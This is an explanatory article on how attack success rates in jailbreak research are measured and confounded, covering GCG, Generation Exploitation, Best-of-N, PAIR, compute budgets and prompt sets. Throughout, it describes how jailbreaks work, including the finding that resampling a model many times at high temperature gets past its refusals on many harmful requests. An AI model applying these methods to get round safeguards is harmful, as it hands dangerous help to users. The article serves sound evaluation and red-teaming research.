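# Confounded before-and-after comparisons in adversarial robustness reporting

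## What an attack success rate measures and what a comparison of two rates claims

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack against an AI system succeeds, as judged by a human or automated grader. Researchers use it to rank attacks. Developers cite it in system cards, the documents they publish to describe how they tested a new model, as evidence that the model resists misuse better than its predecessor. Both uses compare two rates. The comparison is confounded when something other than the named cause also changed between the two measurements. For example, the new model may have been tested with different requests, fewer attempts, or a grader with a stricter standard for what counts as a successful attack. Any of these changes can lower the rate even if the model is no safer.

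Attack success rates come from red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and who can adapt their methods to the system. Much of this work is jailbreaking, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which the user writes prompts meant to get around restrictions on the system's output, such as refusals. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker's instructions conflict with more trusted ones. In direct prompt injection, the user adds these instructions to those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts them in a web page or document that the system reads while it works, and the user is often the victim.

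### The parts of the rate

An evaluator begins with a set of base prompts, the harmful requests before any attack has altered them. The attack rewrites or surrounds each one, and the target model (the model or complete system under attack, with its settings and safeguards) responds. The attack may draw several responses for each base prompt, up to a limit called the attempt budget. A grader then labels each response a success or a failure, and a rule turns the labels into one verdict per base prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the commonest version as

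$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right].$$

$q_i$ is one of $n$ base prompts, $y_{it}$ is the response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. $K_i$ is the number of attempts the attack used on that prompt, which can be smaller than the budget $K$ because an attack may stop once it succeeds. The bracket equals 1 if any response to $q_i$ was a success.

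The denominator of an attack success rate counts requests, so an attack that fails 99 times on a request and then succeeds scores the same on that request as an attack that succeeds every time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the number is a fraction of attack goals.

An attack success rate depends on the target model's settings as well as its weights. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. They counted a base prompt as broken if any attempt in the search succeeded. With a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the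 conversation), the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template that formats the conversation, the numerical precision of the weights and the characters the attack could use. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. Two papers could therefore name the same model and the same attack but report rates 38 points apart.

Attacks vary in ways their names do not reveal. An attack may use one template for every base prompt or build a new input for each. Its designer may have tuned it on the same prompts used to score it or on separate ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers used the label "Top-1" for two different quantities. One was the share of base prompts that at least one variant of the attack could break, and the other was the success rate of the single best variant. If two templates each break a different half of the prompts, the first measure is 100%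 and the second is 50%.

The grader, which many papers call the judge, may be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions. Graders make mistakes, and they can make more on one model's responses than on another's.

An attack success rate also depends on the rule for combining attempts. A one-attempt rate uses a single response per base prompt. An at-least-once rate counts a base prompt as broken if any of $K$ responses passes, so it rises with $K$ even when the attack has not improved. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if all $k$ gradings are harmful. Across eleven combinations of attack, model and grader, going from one grading to ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, a Llama Guard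 model, so it had come from inconsistent grading.

Even a very plain disclosure can leave the counting rule unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. A reader therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

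### Three claims that a difference may support

A difference between two attack success rates may support the claim that an attack is stronger, that a model is safer or that a defence works. The evaluator has to hold different factors constant for each claim.

To show that a new attack is stronger than an old one, the evaluator runs both against the same target model, on the same base prompts, with the same grader and the same rule for combining attempts. The attempt budget is harder to match. Nguyen and colleagues note that equal numbers of responses need not mean equal effort, since some attacks also use gradient calculations or calls to helper models. Beyer and colleagues ask authors to fix either the budget or the success rate and compare the attacks on the other. If neither matches, they consider the comparison often meaningless unless one attack is better on every measure. They also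 want attacks that test many responses kept separate from attacks that refine one prompt and try it once.

To test the claim that a new model is safer, an evaluator changes the model and keeps the attack the same. "The same attack" can mean a static attack set, which is a fixed collection of attacks replayed unchanged on both models. It can also mean an adaptive attack, which is developed or adjusted against each model with the same method and effort, though the actual prompts differ. A static set measures resistance to a known list of attacks. An adaptive attack comes closer to showing what a determined attacker would achieve, but it takes more resources and its result depends on the attacker's skill. Either can support a claim about safety if both models get the same treatment, but comparing a static result for one model with an adaptive result for the other cannot. Kaur argues more generally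 that a harm rate is conditional on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

A defence works if the same underlying model, under the same tests, fails less often with the defence than without it. But a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Beyer and colleagues want every defence paper to report refusals of harmless requests alongside the rate. The tests must also include attacks that the defence wasn't trained on. Their example is R2D2, a model trained against GCG. It holds up fairly well against other attacks that, like GCG, try to force a particular opening to the answer, but it remains susceptible to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. A falling rate on GCG alone would have been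 accurate but a poor guide to whether the defence works. New attacks and defences can also change the style of the responses enough to make the grader misjudge them, so Beyer and colleagues propose that authors check perhaps a hundred responses by hand.

### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

Holding everything else fixed is a good working rule. Chouldechova and colleagues give the reasoning behind it, which also shows where the rule fails.

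The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate. The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. An attack success rate is an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that an attack of a stated kind, under stated conditions, succeeds on a harmful request drawn from some population of requests, where "succeeds" is defined independently of any grader.

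Most papers never state their estimand, and the same number can estimate two different ones. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe, where the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Similarly, "model B broke on fewer of these 100 harmful requests" is a smaller claim than "model B breaks less often on requests like these", and "safer" normally means something like the second.

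Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the two estimands make sense for the claim at hand. They illustrate it with an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. These percentages are comparable because both measure three-year survival. Suppose the researchers instead reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for standard care. Patients on the new treatment would have had one less year in which to die. Neither a larger trial nor a significance test would fix this, because the error lies in what the researchers chose to compare. No serious medical study would make this comparison, but the equivalent is common in red teaming, as when a paper compares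 an old attack's success rate on a single attempt with the rate at which a new attack succeeds at least once in several attempts.

Their other condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to actually measure its estimand. A rate can fail this condition if complying with the base prompts would do no harm, or if the grader's verdicts depart from the definition of success. Validity also requires a sound definition. One could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the rate would provide no information about safety.

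Using an identical procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system, unaware that the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark's contents. The comparison is invalid even though the test did not change. Valid comparisons also do not always require identical procedures. An evaluator measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of it but separate instruments for English and French. The same reasoning supports letting an adaptive jailbreak attack use different words on different models.

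This is in some tension with the standardisation that Beyer and colleagues call for, but less than it first appears. Standard settings are the easiest way to make two estimands match, and they are necessary when papers leave out the template and the precision of the weights. But they don't guarantee that the grader treats both models alike or that the prompts are still unfamiliar to the newer model, so someone has to check both separately.

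### An invented example: from 60% to 30%

Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 60% for its old model and later reports 30% for its new one. It used the same attack both times and allowed one attempt per base prompt. The reported rate has halved, but between the two reports the developer also adopted a stricter grader and a new set of base prompts.

If someone makes the three changes one at a time, the effect of each can be measured. Regrading the old model's responses with the new grader lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 45%. Testing the old model on the new prompts, still with the new grader, lowers it to 35%. Replacing the old model with the new one lowers it to 30%. Of the 30-point drop, the grader accounts for 15 points, the prompts for 10 and the model for 5.

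This split is arithmetically exact, and it still depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the old grader accepted vague, half-useful answers as successes, and the new model's training mainly got rid of such answers. Under the old grader the new model would look much better than the old one. Under the strict grader, which never counted those answers, it would look only a little better. The full set of combinations might be:

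| Grader | Base prompts | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 60% |
| new | old | old | 45% |
| old | new | old | 48% |
| old | old | new | 42% |
| new | new | old | 35% |
| new | old | new | 37% |
| old | new | new | 36% |
| new | new | new | 30% |

Changing the model first takes the rate from 60% to 42%, so the model accounts for 18 points. When it is changed last, it still accounts for 5. The changes interact, and a step-by-step account attributes the interaction to different changes depending on the order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same difficulty in financial forecasting, where analysts explain the gap between two forecasts by swapping inputs one at a time.

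The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses it to explain shifts in data, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to explain a change in a model's performance when several features of the data shift together. In the invented example there are six orders, and the averages are 11 points for the model, 10 for the grader and 9 for the prompts. They add up to 30, and a change with no effect in any combination would get zero. Each additional change doubles the number of runs, so three changes need all eight rows of the table and four would need sixteen.

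The average, 11 points, is probably the wrong figure for the claim that the new model is safer, because it is not the difference between the two models in any test that anyone could run. The difference is 5 points under the new grader and prompts and 18 under the old ones. Both are fair comparisons with different estimands, but the 5 deserves more weight if the developer had good reason to replace the old grader. Getting it takes one extra measurement, a bridging run of the old model under the new conditions, which gives 35% to compare with the new model's 30%. Readers cannot recover any of these differences from the two published figures alone.

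### Failures that need no rate

Much red teaming neither produces nor needs an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour, including unanticipated kinds. Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Benchmarks measure harms already defined, while the team often explores unfamiliar ones, such as those a more persuasive model might allow, and builds the first tests for them.

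If a tester gets a system to produce something it should never produce, and can reproduce it, the system has that flaw, regardless of how many attempts it took or which prompts other testers used. The response must actually be harmful, so grading still matters, but a person can read one response carefully. Kaur gives the weight of such a finding as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that does not exist. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/20, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the output by twenty. For rare failures, a run that finds no failure barely changes those odds, however many prompts it covers.

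The exemption covers only the failures that testers find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team had little access or few resources. NIST says current evaluations may miss failures that attackers with more time or luck would find. A developer who found a flaw in the old model and none in the new one has good evidence that the old model was flawed, but whether the comparison shows an improvement depends on how hard the testers looked each time.

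## Generation Exploitation against GCG: a new attack given more chances than the old one

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model with publicly available weights, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. They concluded that their attack was more effective. Both attacks were tested on the same target model with the same grader, a small language model that Huang and colleagues had trained for the purpose. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each base prompt before grading, while GCG generated one.

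### Where the 89% and the 31% came from

Generation Exploitation keeps the wording of the request and changes how the model picks its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding setting determines how it chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other settings choose at random. A higher temperature gives improbable tokens a better chance, top-k sampling restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. Huang and colleagues used 49 such settings and sampled eight responses under each, for a total of 392. A scoring model then chose the response that looked most harmful, and the grader judged that one.

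GCG keeps the decoding setting fixed and changes the request. Huang and colleagues ran its search for 500 steps on each base prompt, and each step produced a candidate string to add to the prompt. They used the last string to draw a single response, which they passed to the grader.

Chouldechova and colleagues write out what each number estimates. For GCG it is

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GCG}}=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(L(\tau_{500}(P);\phi_0),P)=1\big],$$

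and for Generation Exploitation it is

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GE}}=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\max_{1\le k\le 8}\;J(L_k(P;\phi),P)=1\Big].$$

$P$ is a base prompt drawn from a population $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, and $L$ is the target model. $\tau_{500}$ adds the string that GCG reached at step 500, $\phi_0$ is GCG's one decoding setting, $\Phi$ is the set of 49 settings, and $L_k$ is the $k$-th response sampled under a setting. $J$ is the grader, as before. The two maxima in the second expression equal 1 if any of the 392 responses passes. This simplifies the real procedure slightly, in which the scoring model selected the response to be graded. Chouldechova and colleagues tried it both ways and found that using the scoring model lowered the rate only modestly.

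The GCG figure measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while the Generation Exploitation figure measures how often the attack succeeds at least once in 392 attempts. This is like the medical example, where one patient group was followed for three years and the other for two.

### What repetition does to a success rate

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to some base prompt with probability $p$ each time, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

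$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p=0.01$ on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K=392$ tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Generation Exploitation's rule would almost always count that prompt as broken, while GCG's rule would count it as broken 1% of the time.

| Chance of success per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
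|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The top right cell is close to GCG's reported 31%, so an attack that worked once in a thousand responses could match GCG's published rate if it had 392 attempts and GCG had one. If every base prompt had the same $p$, a rate of 89% over 392 attempts would require a $p$ of only 0.56%.

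Real prompts differ in how easily they break, and the success probability of Generation Exploitation's attempts also varied by setting. If each attempt under setting $\phi$ succeeds with probability $p_\phi$, the chance that all attempts on a prompt fail is the product of $(1-p_\phi)^8$ over the 49 settings, so one permissive setting can break a prompt that would never break under the other 48.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which one arm sent the same text 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the responses differed only through small numerical effects of how the server grouped its work. Putting $K=100$ into the formula would have meant counting nearly the same response a hundred times. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each base prompt, dividing by the number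 of attempts and reporting the median. In its main experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

### A rerun with the attempts held equal

Generation Exploitation combines varied decoding settings with a large number of attempts. To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the 100 base prompts of MaliciousInstruct, which Huang and colleagues had written. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original experiment had stopped at 1.0.

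On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses climbed as the settings became more random. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable, since most settings made little difference on a single attempt. The 7B model's one-attempt rate did rise noticeably with temperature, however, so the setting itself seems to have had some effect on that model.

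One rate can stay flat while the other climbs, even though both come from the same responses, because of how the probability of success is distributed over the prompts. At a low temperature, the model gives almost the same response each time, so a prompt tends to succeed always or never. In an invented set of 100 base prompts, 20 always succeed at that temperature and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the success probability of the first 20 falls to 0.8, and that of the other 80 rises from zero to 0.05.

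| Temperature | The 20 weak prompts | The 80 strong prompts | One-attempt rate | At least one success in 49 | All 49 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20% | 94% | about 0% |

The average is 20% in both rows because small gains on many prompts cancel larger losses on a few. But repeated attempts never break a prompt with a success probability of zero, and raising that probability to 0.05 gives a 92% chance of breaking it within 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same pattern in their histograms of per-prompt probabilities. As the temperature rose, the probability fell for many prompts, while more prompts moved from effectively zero to slightly above it. They found the same pattern on a second set of 160 prompts.

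They describe this as an increase in the entropy of the distribution, meaning that the probabilities are spread over many values instead of concentrated on a few. The variance need not rise as well, and in the invented example it falls, because the probabilities move away from the two extremes. For a fixed average, the at-least-once rate is highest when every prompt has the same probability, and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds. The rate depends most on how many prompts have a probability at or very near zero.

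*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) puts this into a formula. If the per-prompt probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the share of prompts still unbroken after $N$ attempts is approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

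for large $N$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many prompts sit near zero, and then extra attempts help slowly. Two Beta distributions can share an average of 0.2 and still behave very differently. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.8$, most prompts lie near 0 or near 1, and 49 attempts break 61% of them. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=4$, fewer prompts lie so close to zero, and 49 attempts break 92%. A one-attempt rate therefore does not determine the at-least-once rate, and nobody can convert a published figure of one kind into the other without the results for individual prompts.

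The last column of the invented table follows the stricter rule of Monteuuis and colleagues. Under that rule, raising the temperature lowers the attack's success rate from 20% to almost zero. The same change in the model's behaviour makes the attack look far stronger, unchanged or useless, depending on how the evaluator combines the attempts.

Successes found after many attempts are often hard to repeat. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works. The researchers sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, and on average only about 30% of the new responses were harmful. The paper concludes that the attack works more by exploiting randomness in the system than by finding wording that reliably produces harmful responses. This unreliability may not matter to an attacker who needs one answer, but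 it would matter to one who wants to publish a prompt for others to use.

### Asking the same question again

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, a new attack has to outperform it. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, who ran 17 jailbreaks against eight models. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per base prompt, and one success was enough, while the baseline, which sent the requests unaltered, had one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, among the safest models in the study, the baseline's success rate was 31%.

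Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and the at-least-once rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported rate of 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6.

The five-point gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little because the two studies used different graders. Chouldechova and colleagues expect that the graders would mostly agree, but they did not test this. The 0.83 is also weak evidence about how often Llama 2 gives real help with harmful requests, because the temperature of 2.0 is twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had used, many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and a grader that wrongly passes a few responses has 50 chances per prompt to do so. It is much better evidence that jailbreaks with 50 attempts should not have been compared with a one-attempt baseline.

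A newer experiment removes some of these doubts and found a real weakness that testing one response per request had missed. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a common program for running models locally. None of the requests had succeeded with one response each, but with 100, half did, according to a Qwen3 model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

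They had also run eight jailbreaks on the same model and requests with the same grader, and the best reached 30%. Sending the unaltered requests 100 times each beat all eight. That comparison is also unfair, this time to the jailbreaks, which drew at most 25 responses per request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing any attack with two baselines that use unaltered requests. The first has the same decoding settings and number of responses as the attack, and the second has a single response. Comparing the two baselines shows the effect of the extra attempts, and comparing the attack with the first baseline shows the effect of the altered wording.

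Generation Exploitation does not alter the wording, so the first baseline is nearly the same as the attack. A useful control would sample 392 responses under one well-chosen random decoding setting. If that also came near 89%, varying the settings would have added little. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a smaller version of this control, with 49 responses per setting, and attributed the gain to combining highly random decoding with many samples. For attacks that do alter the wording, they suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline than plain resampling.

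### How a baseline's settings move its score

Giving both attacks the same number of attempts would still not guarantee a fair comparison, because the old attack's score also depends on how carefully someone sets it up. Authors usually tune their own attack but run the older one with default settings or copy its published score.

Beyer and colleagues tried six GCG setups on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results show how much each choice matters. Each run used the first 100 requests of HarmBench, another standard collection, with 250 steps of GCG per request. The first row is the reference, and each of the others changes one thing.

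| Setup | At-least-once rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit weights, system prompt | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a common implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

The filter discards strings that no user could type into a chat, such as those containing the model's internal control tokens. With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large for that. A paper that left out the filter would have a much weaker GCG to beat, and few readers would notice.

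Llama-2-7B-Chat begins every reply with a whitespace token before its first word. GCG raises the probability of a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is", and the person running it has to insert the whitespace token into that opening by hand. Without it, the search wastes effort pushing the model away from a token it strongly expects. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG both ways, the correct version had broken 91% of requests after 250 steps and the faulty one 63%. This mistake is harder to spot than a missing system prompt because it raises no error message, and the token usually disappears when software converts the output to readable text. A new attack with a true rate of 75% would appear to beat GCG by 12 points if compared with the faulty version, even though it is 16 points worse than the correct one.

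The 91% is also relevant to the original comparison because it is an at-least-once rate for GCG, over 250 candidate strings, on the smaller sibling of the model on which Huang and colleagues reported 31%. The requests and the grader were different too, so we cannot tell from the two numbers what GCG would have scored with 392 attempts on the 13B model. But they make it quite plausible that most of the 58-point gap came from the scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues propose testing this directly by grading 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces on the way to its last one.

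Many attacks also come in several versions, and a baseline's score depends on which one the evaluator picks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this for PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request. PAIR has three instruction templates for that model, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Maple and colleagues ran each template with one, two and three rounds of rewording on 100 HarmBench requests. With three rounds against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%.

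They propose two measures to report beside the usual rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best configuration is from the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}.$$

It is 0 when all configurations perform equally and approaches 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of base prompts that at least one configuration breaks:

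$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of configurations, $S(v)$ the base prompts that configuration $v$ breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ all the base prompts. For PAIR on Mistral-7B the best rate is 69% and the mean over the nine configurations is 39.7%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is 0.425. They found a more extreme case in bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. Over 36 configurations on the same model, the best rate was 81%, the mean about 16% and the Union Coverage 100%.

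The Variant Sensitivity Measure is useful for interpreting a baseline. Suppose two attacks have best rates of 80% and 50%, and Variant Sensitivity Measures of 0.8 and 0.2. Their mean rates are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the higher best rate does worse on average. But the measure depends heavily on which configurations a paper includes. In the bijection grid for Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 cells are zero. Adding more settings that never work would raise the measure without changing the threat, so papers should report it with the full list of configurations, as Maple and colleagues also ask.

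Union Coverage, like Generation Exploitation's 89%, is an at-least-once rate, so it grows with the number of configurations. The 88% for PAIR comes from three runs per request and the 69% from one. Maple and colleagues read the gap as evidence that different templates break different requests, which probably explains some of it. But PAIR is random, so running the best template three times would also have broken more than 69%. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 19-point gap comes from using different templates and how much from repeated runs.

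They anticipate the objection that the best configuration is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that it should be reported, but reply that an attacker can also try several configurations in turn, and the best single rate leaves out requests that succeed only under other configurations.

### Equal attempts or equal compute

The same argument is the best defence of Generation Exploitation, because real attackers can try many times. Someone who has downloaded Llama 2 can sample from it repeatedly, and no company will see the requests or suspend the account. The attacker needs a way to recognise a useful answer among 392, but Generation Exploitation included a scoring model for that. Even if nobody deliberately repeats a request, a model with millions of users receives an enormous number of attempts. An at-least-once rate may describe these risks better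 than a one-attempt rate.

Many attempts can also take little computation. GCG's one graded response followed a search that, with default settings, makes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each base prompt, along with 500 backward passes to calculate gradients. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) put the final response at less than 0.01% of the total computation. At that rate, 392 responses of similar length would take less than 4% of the computation GCG had already used. So although Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 times as many responses as GCG, GCG probably used at least 25 times as much computation.

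This defends the new attack but not the published comparison, because if attackers can make many attempts, so can GCG's users. Beyer, Scholten and their co-authors tested this by letting GCG and other attacks use part of their computation for extra responses. With total computation held equal, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points. A fair test would give both attacks the same allowance and plot each one's success rate as the allowance grows.

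*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of responses drawn from the target model. The count included refusals and any responses an attack used to warm up. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 200 HarmBench requests and Meta's Llama Guard 4 as grader, which of two attacks did better depended on the number of responses allowed. After five responses, TAP, which has a language model explore a branching tree of rewordings, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Either result alone would have supported a misleading claim about which attack is stronger.

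Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on another model, Vicuna-7B. An attack that rewrites requests led one that wraps them in a fictional story by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses and the story attack drew one. When both could draw up to five, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. They point out that the new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. An attack designed for a large allowance can perform much worse if an evaluator reduces that allowance without adapting the attack.

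He and colleagues give three reasons for counting responses. Every attack that works through the model's ordinary interface needs them, whereas only some use a helper model or gradients. Providers limit access and watch for abuse, so a real attacker can get only a limited number of responses. And anyone can count them, even for a model whose size is secret. The count leaves out the use of helper models, which He and colleagues track separately. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request with a helper model before sending it, needed only 3.9 responses per request on average to reach 98.7% across five models, but it called its helper far more often than some rivals did.

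Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. One pass through a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ of them. At each step, their template attack generates and grades a response, PAIR also runs a helper model, and GCG tests 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient. The totals put very different attacks on one scale, whatever hardware they run on. They report how much computation an attack needs, on average, to break half the requests.

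Attacks can rank differently by success within a fixed number of steps than by the computation they need. On one version of Tulu 3, an open 8B model, PAIR broke 75% of requests within ten steps and the template attack broke 67%, but PAIR needed about twice as much computation to reach 50%. GCG broke 52% within ten steps and needed more than six times as much computation as PAIR to reach 50%.

Whether to count responses or operations depends on what limits the attacker. Against a hosted model, responses are the better measure because each one risks detection, and as Beyer and colleagues note in their position paper, a provider can easily filter a stream of near-identical requests. For a downloaded model like Llama 2, the main limit is computation, so operations are the better measure. The objection from He and colleagues that nobody outside the company can calculate the operations for a closed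 model does not apply to Llama 2.

Which attack wins may well depend on whether they are compared on a single response or at equal computation. On a single response, plain sampling from Llama 2 13B succeeded about 20% of the time in the rerun, below the 31% that Huang and colleagues reported for GCG. These figures come from separate studies, so they are only weak evidence that GCG would lead at the left-hand end of the plot. At equal computation, Generation Exploitation may well lead, since GCG would have to stop after a small fraction of its 500 steps. However, GCG needs less computation than its default settings suggest. Beyer and colleagues found that it reaches substantial success rates with far fewer steps, so its curve should start early as well.

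Drawing such curves takes less new work than it might seem, provided the authors have kept and graded every response. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses an exact calculation for this. If $k$ of $M$ stored responses to a base prompt succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

For a prompt with four successes among 392 responses, this gives a success rate of 1% for one attempt, 42% for 50 and 100% for all 392. Averaging over the prompts gives the attack's success rate for any number of attempts up to 392. Huang and colleagues could have calculated all these rates for Generation Exploitation from the responses they had, including the one-attempt rate that should have been compared with GCG's 31%.

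## A 160-question test and the choice of harmful prompts

Two attacks with equal attempt budgets can still be incomparable if their authors tried them on different requests. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, also has a problem with its requests. The researchers merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of forbidden use and assembled ten questions for each. They took some questions from earlier collections, generated others with a language model, and had two annotators confirm that each question violated the policy for its category. The published version covers nine models, one more than the earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024).

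Even without an attack, between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the 160 questions counted as successes. Either these models readily help with harmful requests, or many of the questions are not harmful.

Six of the 16 categories account for more than three quarters of the no-attack successes, although they hold 60 of the 160 questions. They are unauthorised professional advice, infringement of well-being, adult content, political activities, impersonation and undisclosed use of AI. Averaged over the models, their no-attack rates ranged from 78% to 94%, the rate for undisclosed use of AI. None of the other ten categories exceeded 34%, and the rates for illegal activities and terrorist content were 3% and 8%.

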